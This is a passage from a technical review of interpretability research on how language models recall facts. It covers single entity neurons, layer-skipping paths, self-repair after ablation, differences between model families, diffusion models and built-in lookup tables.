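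The choice of strength also favours success, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200, and reported the best. They say this may make the results too optimistic. The comparison with the wrong neuron is fair only if that neuron was also tested at nine strengths. Activating a neuron far above its normal level may also work in ways that have little to do with ordinary recall, because its output can then outweigh everything else in the vector. A fixed strength of 1 would show what the neuron does at the level it reaches when the model reads the name.

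Scoring by the first token can count wrong answers as correct. For example, "United" would be counted as correct for the United Kingdom even if the model was about to write "United States". This scoring can also miss correct answers that begin with an unexpected word. The controls' low scores suggest that lenient scoring alone can't explain the 63.3%, but some of the successes may be wrong answers of the right type that happen to begin with the right token.

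The main difficulty in choosing between the two accounts is that another 25 layers run after the Obama neuron in layer 2 and may supply most of the facts. Only an injection with the later layers frozen could show how much they contribute. The result supports compact recognition but leaves open whether the attributes become available at once.

Yona and colleagues also tried to change a fact at the same site. They optimized a vector to make the model name a different spouse when it was added in layer 2 at Obama's name. The optimization penalized changes to six other facts, such as his birthplace and party. This was a single case, and the vector wasn't limited to the Obama neuron. As with ROME, a successful edit of this kind would be little evidence of where the model keeps the original fact.

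### Whether the neurons track entities or names

If a neuron represents Obama himself, it should respond no matter how a text refers to him. Yona and colleagues repeated the search with variations of three names. Most alternative spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its spelled-out form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several languages and scripts.

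The acronym and the translations are the most informative because they share few or no tokens with the original. A simple logical AND on the tokens "Barack" and "Obama" couldn't recognize the name in another script. The model must therefore link the different forms at or before the neuron, which is in layer 1 for Paris. The embeddings may already link them in part, if training gave translations of the same name similar vectors. The evidence covers only three names, all extremely common in training data.

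The list of 200 entities points in a different direction. Three pairs of entities share a top neuron:

| First entity | Second entity | Shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Empire of Japan | 7726 in layer 1 |
| Madrid | Atlético de Madrid | 10473 in layer 2 |
| Troy | Helen of Troy | 17460 in layer 2 |

The city of Madrid and a football club whose name ends in "Madrid" are different entities, as are the city of Troy and a woman from Greek myth whose name ends in "Troy". The researchers measured the activations at this shared last word, so the simplest explanation is that the neuron responds to "Madrid" or "Troy" and takes little account of the words before it.

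The entities in these pairs are also related in meaning, but the shared final word seems to matter more than the topic, because related entities whose names end differently don't share neurons in the list. "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" have different neurons, although both refer to the same person. "Rome" and "Roman Republic" also have different neurons. "Mexico" and "New Mexico" are the only pair in the list whose names end in the same word but which don't share a neuron. The neuron for "Mexico" is in layer 1, and the one for "New Mexico" is in layer 4.

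Troy and Helen of Troy also differ in the ablation test, where their shared neuron passes the filter for Troy but fails it for Helen. The neuron responds consistently to both names, but the model seems to rely on it only for the city. Some other component must then distinguish Helen, probably by using the word "Helen".

A similar question applies to many film titles, such as "Up", "Cars", "Lost" and "Seven", which all have neurons that pass the filter. A search prompt such as "The origin of Seven" contains almost nothing to suggest a film, so the search may have found a neuron for the number. If so, to answer who directed "Seven", later layers would have to combine that neuron's output with the word "directed" to identify the film.

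The two sets of results are compatible if the neurons track names rather than entities. A neuron for the name "Japan" could respond to its translations and misspellings and also to "Empire of Japan". This would be more abstract than detecting a fixed sequence of tokens, but less abstract than representing a particular entity. A name with two meanings would give a clearer test. For example, the list has a single entry for Georgia, which could be the country or the American state. If the same neuron responded equally to both in texts that make the meaning clear, it would be tracking the name.

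### Results in the other models

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave nearly the same results as the base model, with 123 neurons passing the ablation filter instead of 131. This shows that instruction training leaves the neurons largely intact. The result isn't an independent replication, though, because the Instruct model started from the base model's weights.

Qwen3-8B, a later model in the same family, is a better test. Its candidates are also concentrated in early layers, but the effects are weaker. For 42 of the 200 entities, the neuron passed the ablation filter and the model answered correctly with the name present. Suppressing the Obama neuron gave noisy results, so Yona and colleagues showed London and Paris, which were more cleanly separated from each other. An example chosen this way can show that the effect exists in Qwen3-8B, but not how common it is.

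Far fewer candidates passed the ablation filter outside the Qwen family. The table compares the base Qwen2.5 model with the other families. Injection in this comparison used up to five neurons. It also used a different criterion, which required the answer to have at least 30% of the probability it had with the name present and a clear advantage over both no injection and injection of the wrong neuron.

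| Model | Pass the ablation filter, out of 200 | Injection succeeds | Same neuron for other forms of a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 of 131 | No comparable rate |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 of 37 | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 of 33 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 of 40 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 of 40 | 40% |

OLMo's injection rate is 62%, slightly higher than Qwen2.5-7B's 57%, but it applies to far fewer neurons. Suppressing OLMo's Obama neuron also damaged recall for the control entity, so the neuron is less selective than its counterpart in Qwen2.5-7B.

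Injection succeeded for only 5 of the 200 entities (2.5%) in each of Llama and Mistral. Yet these two models most often kept the same top neuron when the form of a name changed. So a neuron can respond to several forms of a name without being able to make the model recall facts about the entity. The stability of the Paris and FBI neurons in Qwen2.5-7B across languages and acronyms is therefore evidence of what they respond to, but only injection tests whether they can make the model recall facts.

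Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain why the neurons are so much clearer in Qwen2.5-7B. Model design may also matter, as might the larger role of early attention that Choe and colleagues found in Qwen models. The method could also contribute, because Yona and colleagues developed the fullest version of their analysis on Qwen2.5-7B. Their score picks single neurons for their consistency, so a model would score lower if it used three neurons per entity or if its entity neurons were less consistent across prompts.

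Hochman and colleagues found that most facts need several layers, but they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, where the evidence for entity cells is weaker. Their results and those from Qwen2.5-7B may therefore reflect differences between the models rather than a contradiction.

The results in all seven models may not apply to less common entities, because the tests used famous ones. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 neurons, while Wikipedia has articles on millions of subjects, so the model can't have a separate early neuron for each subject. It might have dedicated neurons for Paris and Obama, which appear very often in its training data, and use shared neurons for less common names. The 200 entities tested are among those most likely to have dedicated neurons.

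### From the first version to the revised one

The abstract of the first version presented the results as favouring compact retrieval over purely gradual enrichment. The revised abstract drops that comparison and describes the neurons as access points for factual knowledge. It adds that the clearest causal evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B and that the effects vary between model families. The revised claim fits the experiments better, since none of them measured when the attributes themselves become available.

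No independent group appears to have published a direct replication by early December 2026. Other work supports the idea that single neurons can be useful units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts. In a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps and used them to change the answer. These results make entity cells more plausible but don't show that an entity has only one.

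A second experiment by Yavuz gives a reason to doubt that. It used questions with an intermediate answer, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on a question that asks only for the country into a run on the full question. This often changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". Copying the activations of random neurons never did.

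Yavuz then tested all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons for each question in three small models. The full group had changed the model's preference in 28 cases. A single neuron was enough in eight of these, but in 17, at least two combinations with no neuron in common could each produce the change, so neither was indispensable. These neurons were at the end of the prompt rather than at the subject, and the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters. Still, although injecting Obama's neuron in Qwen2.5-7B can make the model answer as if the question were about Obama, a different set of neurons might do so equally well.

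## How many layers one fact needs in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3

Hochman and colleagues studied whole layers instead of neurons. They asked which layers must process the subject before the model can give the right answer, and whether other layers could replace them. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts with one-token answers that the model predicted correctly.

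### Where processing of the subject can stop

Their first operation, called lock, copies the subject's vectors after a chosen layer into all higher layers, so they stop changing while the network processes the rest of the prompt as usual. If the researchers lock "Angela Merkel" too early, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with a word such as "The". If they lock it after layer 9, the model answers "German". The attribute-sufficient layer is the earliest layer at which locking preserves the right answer.

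This layer is number 4.61 on average in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. The paper's other averages imply that layer numbering starts at 0, so the subject needs an average of about 5.6 of Llama's 32 layers and 9.0 of Qwen's 36. For some facts, it needs 15 or 20.

Agarwal's patches in a smaller Llama model could still change the answer at around layer 18. The two results are compatible because later layers can keep reading the name long after it needs no more processing. Most of these answers don't seem to need the late MLP outputs where Kukreja and colleagues found the clearest attributes.

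However, an attribute-sufficient vector may not contain the word "German", because the layers that still run at the end of the prompt might supply it. The test can also fail even when the information is already present, because after locking at layer 3, layer 25 has to read a layer-3 vector, and layer 25 may be unable to use information in that form.

### Which layers the model can skip

The second operation, isolate, tests whether a chosen list of layers is enough. It needs a second prompt about a subject of the same type, with the same number of tokens in the same positions but a different answer. For Merkel, the researchers used "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". They then ran the Merkel prompt with these changes at the name:

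1. The first layer on the list receives the embeddings of "Angela Merkel", as if no layer had come before it.
2. Each later layer on the list receives the output of the previous layer on the list.
3. The layers in between receive the vectors from the Gates run.

The skipped layers can still pass information from the name to later words, but that information is about Gates. If the model answers "German" anyway, it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name.

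The researchers found such a list with a greedy search, which takes the longest jump that works at each step. In the Merkel example, feeding the embeddings directly into layer 5 made the model answer "English". Feeding them into layer 4 gave "German", so layer 4 became the first layer on the path. From there, the longest successful jump was to layer 8. The search stops when it reaches the attribute-sufficient layer, or earlier if locking the latest output already gives the right answer.

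Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal path, meaning that removing any layer from it would disrupt the answer. It need not be the shortest path, because a greedy search tests very few of the more than four billion possible subsets of Llama's 32 layers. A long first jump might also force the search to use more layers later than a shorter jump would have.

The search checks only the model's top answer, so it can overstate or understate how much a layer matters. A layer counts as essential if skipping it lets "English" narrowly overtake "German", but as unnecessary if skipping it lowers the probability of "German" from 90% to 50% and "German" still comes first.

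### A short, nearly continuous path in Llama

The published path lengths include the embedding as a step, so the number of layers is one lower.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attribute-sufficient layer, counting from 0 | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Layers up to and including it | 5.61 | 8.97 |
| Mean path length, including the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Layers on the path | 4.91 | 6.97 |
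| Layers skipped | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |

The paper's title calls retrieval "non-contiguous", which fits Qwen better than Llama. On average, Qwen uses 7.0 of its first 9.0 layers, while Llama uses 4.9 of its first 5.6. Two-thirds of Llama's paths skip no layers, and the rest skip about two. Llama therefore seems to build up a fact over a short, nearly continuous run of layers that ends within the first fifth of the network.

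Much of this build-up may be detokenization, which combines a subject's tokens into one representation, rather than added facts. Detokenization alone took one to five layers when Busigin and Pinter tested Llama and similar models, so it could account for much of a five-layer path. One-token subjects such as "France" would show how many layers the model needs without detokenization, but they made up at most 28 of the 2,000 subjects in the Llama test.

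A necessary layer may also correct an earlier layer instead of adding information. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families, including Llama 3, neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The paper suggests that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. If layer 3 added "German", "French" and "Polish" for Merkel and layer 4 removed the last two, layer 4 would be necessary even though it added no new information.

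Patrawala and colleagues measured this cancellation on general text, not on the names in factual prompts, so it is only a possible explanation for some layers on the paths. The cancellation also affects how far the older results apply to Llama, because Geva and colleagues developed their account of gradual enrichment partly on GPT-2, one of the two model families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no cancellation.

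The path lengths are good evidence that no single layer turns the name into a sufficient vector for most facts in these two models. They are much weaker evidence about neurons, because the method counts a layer the same way whether the model needs one of its neurons or thousands. One layer of the path could still contain an entity cell for Merkel.

### What the final vector can do alone

The researchers next tested whether the vector from the attribute-sufficient layer is enough without the processing that led to it. The table shows how often the model failed to give the right answer on primary paths, which end at or before that layer.

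| Intervention at the name | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual vectors above the attribute-sufficient layer | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Final vector in all higher layers, counterfactual vectors below | 44.5% | 56.05% |
| Final vector on the path and in all higher layers, counterfactual vectors elsewhere | 34.45% | 53.2% |
| Final vector in every layer | 37.0% | 62.65% |

The model almost always failed when later layers could read only the counterfactual subject, so it must normally take information from the name after the attribute-sufficient layer. But supplying the final vector only from that point on was often not enough. In this test, unlike in the lock test, the words after the name had already received information about Gates from the lower layers.

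That information could have caused the failures, or the model could have needed something from Merkel's earlier vectors to process the words after the name. Conflicting information can't explain all the failures, because they were still common when the final vector replaced the name's vectors in every layer and nothing about Gates remained. But in that version, the earliest layers received a vector from much later in the network, which could itself cause failures.

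A more direct test of each path layer's contribution gave the layer counterfactual vectors as input but restored its correct output at the name. Later words could then get no information about Merkel from the name in that layer. If the model still answered correctly, the layer only had to transform the subject's vector.

In Llama, 50.1% of primary paths had at least one layer that also had to pass information to later words, compared with 63.8% in Qwen. The Llama paths with such a layer averaged 7.4 steps, while the others averaged 4.4.

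About 15% of all paths, including the alternative paths described below, needed such a transfer in layer 0. Hochman and colleagues had not expected this, because the name's vectors are still its embeddings at that point. Information about the name's raw tokens may sometimes move to the words after it, with part of the recognition happening there. A search for entity cells at the last subject token would miss that part of recall.

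### Whether the model identifies the subject first

If the model recognizes Merkel before it retrieves her language, some vector on the path should identify her. Hochman and colleagues looked for one with Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues that inserts a vector into another prompt to make the model describe it. Their prompt described Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ended with a placeholder. They took the last subject token's vector from each layer of the path, tried inserting it at every layer of the new run, and checked whether the model wrote the subject's full name.

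This worked for only 12.9% of primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The researchers concluded that the model often retrieves an attribute without an identity that Patchscopes can detect. This seems to contradict the idea that recognition comes first.

A vector can distinguish Merkel from everyone else without enabling the model to spell her name. A language model rarely has to reconstruct a name from one vector, because it can usually copy the name from earlier in the text. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested how much of the name the vector contains by training an extra input vector to make the model write out the name belonging to the vector before it.

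Without the original text, Morand and colleagues' best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, and many of the failures were similar in meaning to the right name. With the text, one of these models, Phi-2, reached 93%. Without the text, it reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, so the method doesn't simply recover any preceding tokens. The 65% isn't directly comparable with the rates for Llama and Qwen, because Morand and colleagues used older Pythia and Phi models and got their best results from middle layers. But it does show that a prompt without training can miss much of the information about identity.

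The wording of the prompt may matter too. When Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B to repeat a word, it reproduced 64% of multi-token words from the vectors of layers 5 to 7. These were ordinary words, which may be easier than names.

Patchscopes can also give unstable results. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), its average score on a Llama 3 model rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same tests one after another instead of in parallel.

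The models therefore probably recognize a much larger share of subjects than the rates of 12.9% and 9.1%. These rates count against the idea that the model always forms a vector from which it can write the name, but they are weak evidence against a neuron or group of neurons that identifies Merkel in a form only later layers can use.

### Alternative paths to the same answer

Hochman and colleagues looked for other paths by repeating the search without requiring the path to end by the original attribute-sufficient layer. They found a different path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths ended much later, near layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen, and were longer, averaging 9.47 and 10.47 steps including the embedding. They also skipped far more layers, an average of 6.46 in Llama and 10.4 in Qwen.

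Parts of the two paths were sometimes interchangeable. The researchers joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of its alternative and tested the combination. At least one combination worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, with averages of 2.75 and 4.13 successful combinations per prompt. One layer in the primary path can therefore do what takes several layers in the alternative, or the reverse.

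If an alternative path skips the layer that contains a supposed Merkel neuron and the model still answers "German", the model doesn't need that neuron to retrieve the fact. The search tested whole layers, so it can't show whether one other neuron or many replaced it.

The paths also varied with the relation. Finding a place's continent sometimes took fewer layers than finding an organization's headquarters, but the ranking of relations differed between the two models and between primary and alternative paths. The difference between primary and alternative paths suggests that the alternative paths don't just repeat the same steps later in the network, since that should have kept the relations in roughly the same order.

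The depth of the alternative paths depends strongly on the method. The greedy search tends to select late layers because it takes the longest jump that works. The counterfactual vectors also affect the depth. The researchers showed this by repeating the search and giving each skipped layer the subject's vector from the path instead of the vector for Gates.

| | Llama, original | Llama, no counterfactual | Qwen, original | Qwen, no counterfactual |
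|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary path length | 5.91 | 5.88 | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Alternative path length | 9.47 | 8.99 | 10.47 | 10.69 |
| End of alternative path (layer) | 13.93 | 17.73 | 18.06 | 20.87 |

The path lengths barely changed, so interference from the second subject probably doesn't explain why the primary paths need several layers. But the alternative paths ended about three to four layers later. Hochman and colleagues suggest that conflicting information had forced the model to compute the attribute earlier. An end near layer 14 is therefore partly a result of the experiment and doesn't mark a fixed location for a backup copy of the fact.

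### How self-repair can hide a component's role

Other research has found that models can partly compensate for damage within a single run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer at a time from Chinchilla 7B while it completed CounterFact prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, a form of self-repair they called the Hydra effect.

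To measure self-repair, researchers compare a component's direct effect on the answer's score with its total effect. The direct effect is what its output adds to the score if everything else stays the same. The total effect also includes the changes in later layers. Suppose a component directly adds 0.5 to the score of "German", but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2. Later components have made up the remaining 0.3:

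self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

An ablation study would measure only the loss of 0.2 and underestimate what the component did in the normal run. In the middle layers of Chinchilla, self-repair restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues attributed part of this to later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but do so less after an ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they replaced single attention heads on general text, across several model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. They estimated that normalization might account for about 30% of the repair. Before predicting, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a component often shortens the vector, so the model divides by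 a smaller number and the remaining evidence for the answer grows.

The effect can be large enough to make essential components look unimportant. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", partly because three attention heads copy her name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. "Mary" had scored 2.57 higher than "John", and this lead shrank by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. When they removed the backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

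Gong and colleagues proved that measuring single components in an undamaged model cannot distinguish a backup that is completely inactive in normal runs from a component with no role. They therefore measured each candidate's effect before and after removing the main heads, and ranked the candidates by how much the effect grew. This identified the known backups with a ROC AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the undamaged model. The same procedure could test an entity cell, by suppressing it and looking for neurons that then become more important for its entity.

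Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation, in which nothing switches on after the damage. They varied the strength λ of an important neuron's signal while models judged statements true or false. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it is reversed. Between these values, the contribution E of a later component followed a nearly straight line:

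E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the component's contribution without the signal, and γ is its fixed response to the signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the normal run, the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which works against the right answer. Without the signal, it contributes +1, which supports the right answer. In an ablation study, this might look like a backup switching on, although the component follows the same rule in both runs.

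In four models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 68 of 81 later components responded reliably in this way, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues chose components connected with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ for other tasks. On their account, real backups could still exist elsewhere, but compensation after an ablation isn't enough to show that the model keeps a spare mechanism for the same fact.

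### Whether normal runs use the alternative paths

The alternative paths in Llama and Qwen are a different kind of redundancy from the self-repair experiments, where later components respond on their own to a change in their input. In the path search, researchers redirect the subject's vectors, for example by feeding the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" directly into a middle layer. In a normal run, that layer receives the embeddings only in combination with the outputs of all earlier layers. It may be able to process them alone because its usual input still contains them.

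Successful patches show that the deeper layers can produce the answer under the experimental conditions, but Hochman and colleagues say they don't know whether the model uses these alternative paths in normal runs. The deeper layers might contribute to every answer, or they might have an ability left over from training that the model doesn't use.

One reason for this caution is that common interventions often produce internal states unlike any in normal runs, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In small artificial networks, such states could produce the expected answer through hidden pathways the network didn't normally use.

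*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) looked for this problem in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. After a successful intervention, Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to their usual ranges and measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on neurons outside those ranges.

This is some reassurance about ordinary patching, but less about the alternative paths. When Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in the models, their test detected 80% to 94% of the cases where an intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism and pushed neurons outside their usual ranges. It detected at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. They also tested grammar, pronouns and name copying, not factual recall. Their standard interventions changed one layer at a time,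 while an alternative path reroutes the subject past six to ten layers and so departs much further from a normal run.

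## Differences between model families and architectures

Most of the experiments so far covered only a few models, and their methods varied, so some of the disagreements may come from differences between the models. Choe and colleagues ran the same tests on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used 100 CounterFact prompts that the models answered correctly. The DeepSeek models they tested are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger model R1.

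### Early attention in Qwen models

Choe and colleagues repeated causal tracing at the last subject token. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring the early MLPs had the largest effect. In Qwen models, restoring early attention also had a large effect.

Their second test, called severing, restores the subject's vector in the noisy run but holds the attention or MLP output at its noisy value. They applied it to the layers where the tracing effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

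| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |

By this test, Qwen2.5-1.5B depends less on attention than GPT-2 XL does. A third test gave a different result. The researchers zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token and measured a version of the attributes rate that also counts near-synonyms. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell sharply when they zeroed the early MLPs. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it also fell sharply when they zeroed early attention.

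Choe and colleagues trust the third test more. They argue that information can bypass a severed attention layer, so severing the layer understates what attention does.

The design of the severing test may be a simpler explanation. Restoring the vector at "Merkel" gives the MLPs there a clean input, but the "Angela" position is still noisy. Attention can carry little clean information from it, so holding attention at its noisy value changes little. In an undamaged run, however, zeroing attention does remove the information from the first name. The two results are therefore compatible, and the 8.25% doesn't show that Qwen can do without early attention.

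### Whether early attention stores facts

Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers. But attention might only combine the name's tokens so that the MLPs can look up the facts. If information from "Angela" never reaches "Merkel", the MLPs receive only a surname, and the attributes rate would fall even if attention stored no facts. The MLP column of the table fits this reading, because most of the restored effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B disappears when the MLPs can't respond.

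When causal tracing was repeated with 100 prompts whose subjects are a single token, early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B than in the GPT models. Joining the tokens of a multi-token name therefore can't be the whole explanation for this difference.

This still doesn't show that attention stores the fact. Attention at a position can also read that position itself, so after noise corrupts the embedding of "France", restoring the clean attention output brings back a signal that identifies France, which the MLPs can use to look up the fact. Attention can in principle store some associations, as the heads that link "iPod" to "Apple" in GPT-2 show, but no test here distinguishes storing the fact from passing on the subject's identity in Qwen.

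Busigin and Pinter's tests on split words in Llama 2 7B also suggest that early attention mainly assembles the pieces of a word. Three heads in layer 1 produced most of attention's effect, and their outputs pointed only weakly towards the whole word's embedding (average cosine similarity 0.053). Kaplan and colleagues ran a similar test with facts. They split one-token country names in two, asked for the capitals, and concluded that the MLPs rebuild the word.

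If Qwen works the same way, its early attention would help entity cells rather than compete with them. A neuron can respond to "Angela Merkel" at the second token only after attention has brought in information from the first. The candidate neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that passed the ablation filter were all in layers 1 to 5, where attention could already have combined the tokens.

Model family doesn't fully predict the pattern. Early attention also had a notable effect in GPT-2 Large, and zeroing it in Llama 3.2 3B clearly lowered the attributes rate. One DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. The other DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models they started from, so the pattern probably forms during the original training.

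Choe and colleagues found no single design feature that explains the difference between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B have MLPs of similar width and the same type of attention, but early MLPs dominate in Llama and early attention dominates in Qwen. The training data or a combination of design choices may matter.

### Models with many experts per layer

Many recent models replace each MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs, only a few of which process each token. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a layer's effect on recalling a fact comes from one expert. They added noise to the subject and restored outputs at the end of the prompt.

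In layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, one expert accounted for 51.4% of the layer's average effect. In layer 19 of Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 2 of 8 experts per token, the selected expert had less effect than the other experts active for the same prompts. The two active experts together did better than other pairs.

The Qwen3 expert is very different from an entity cell. It contributes to many unrelated answers, since Lu and colleagues considered only experts that were active for at least half of the facts in their selection set. It also contains many neurons and acts at the end of the prompt, where the model extracts the answer. The experiment doesn't show how these models recognize the subject.

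### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream use the text on both sides of a word, so in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is" they can use "mother tongue" when processing the name.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, adapted causal tracing to LLaDA-8B. They replaced the subject with mask tokens, which were common in the model's training, instead of adding noise. They then restored parts of the early layers at the subject's position. An effect of 1 means the right answer regained all its lost probability. Layer numbers start at 0.

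| Part restored at the subject | Effect |
|---|---|
| Any single MLP layer | About 0.03 or less |
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLPs 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

The eight MLPs each have an effect of at most 0.03, so their separate effects sum to no more than 0.24, but together they recover 0.781. No single MLP layer in this model is enough to restore the answer, as gradual enrichment predicts. This contradicts the strictest form of compact retrieval, in which the output of one early layer would be enough.

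It doesn't exclude a weaker form, in which a neuron in layer 1 identifies Merkel and the MLPs in layers 2 to 8 respond to its output. As in tracing with noise, the later MLPs might fail to respond to this neuron when researchers restore it alone. Restoring all eight layers supplies the later MLPs' outputs from the clean run, regardless of what triggered them. The joint result therefore shows that the early block is enough to recover the fact, but not what each layer contributes.

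Guo and colleagues interpret the results to mean that MLPs look up a fact in a representation that layer-0 attention prepares. Restoring attention and the MLPs separately recovers a total of 1.019, slightly more than the 0.943 recovered by restoring both together, so these results don't show that each part depends on the other being restored. This is unsurprising because the clean MLP outputs already reflect the clean attention before them. In another run, with 550 facts, restoring the MLPs of layers 0 to 8 recovered 0.917 without any attention outputs, leaving little for attention to add.

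Windows of ten layers also produced a second peak, at layers 18 to 25. To test whether this peak marked a second place of retrieval, the researchers restored the early layers while holding the late ones at their values from the masked run. The effect fell from 0.946 to 0.019. Restoring the late layers worked equally well whether or not the early ones were blocked. The late layers therefore mainly carry forward what the early layers retrieve. A second diffusion model, Dream-7B, showed a similar overall pattern.

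Guo and colleagues tested what layer-0 attention contributes by limiting which words the subject could attend to. 84% of the attention effect remained when the subject could attend only to the relation words, and 21% remained when it could attend only to the name's own tokens. They concluded that attention mixes the relation into the subject's vector before the MLPs retrieve the fact. If so, the MLPs would receive different inputs for Merkel's "mother tongue" and her "birthplace", and an entity cell for Merkel would have to respond to both.

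Part of the 84% effect may come from better use of the question and involve little information about who the subject is. The relation words are visible in the masked run too, so the subject position can get no new information from them at layer 0. The runs can differ there only in how strongly that position attends to each word.

### The last MLP of GPT-2 small

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh analysed the last of the 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small. The combined output of its neurons, taken alone, placed the right answer among the ten highest-scoring words for only 18 of 160 factual prompts. Some of these 18 were nearly fixed phrases, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

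Balogh concluded that this layer mostly strengthens or weakens candidates that earlier layers supplied. He also identified seven neurons that respond to features of ordinary text. When at least five of them were active, the MLP on average lowered the probability of the correct next word.

Both accounts place retrieval well before the last layer, so the result favours neither. It also comes from one small model, and in the larger models that Kukreja and colleagues tested, some MLPs clearly promoted a subject's attributes quite late. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every MLP that affects an answer retrieves facts.

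### Models with a built-in lookup table

Some recent models have an explicit version of compact retrieval. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that ordinary transformers waste early layers on rebuilding what could be a table entry. They cite the six layers that Vicuna 13B needed to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales". Their module, Engram, looks such entries up:

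1. At each position, it takes the last two and the last three tokens and uses a fixed formula to turn each sequence into row numbers in several large tables.
2. It fetches the vectors in those rows, which training has adjusted like any other parameters.
3. It compares them with the residual stream to compute a gate between 0 and 1, multiplies the result by the gate and adds it to the stream.

The rows depend only on the tokens, while the gate also depends on context. A row is therefore tied more closely to specific tokens than the Paris neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, which responds to the city's name in several languages.

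Cheng and colleagues trained two 26.7-billion-parameter models on the same data, with the same computation per token. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. The other had fewer experts and used 5.7 billion of its parameters for tables at layers 2 and 15 of 30.

Engram's tables changed what the early layers did. In vocabulary projections, the Engram model's intermediate predictions were closer to its final ones than the ordinary model's were to its own, especially in the early layers. At the last token of named entities, layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled about layer 12 of the ordinary model, on a measure of whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar.

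A lookup in layer 2 thus seems to replace several layers of ordinary processing. This supports the view that models without a table use those layers to build up their representations of names. However, similarity between layers doesn't show what the replaced layers had been doing. They might have combined tokens or added attributes, and a table row could supply the result of either.

A single table also worked best early in the model. In a 12-layer model, placing it at layer 2 gave a lower loss than placing it at layer 1 or any deeper layer. Cheng and colleagues explain that the gate needs the context provided by one round of attention, but that by later layers the model has already done much of the computation the table could save.

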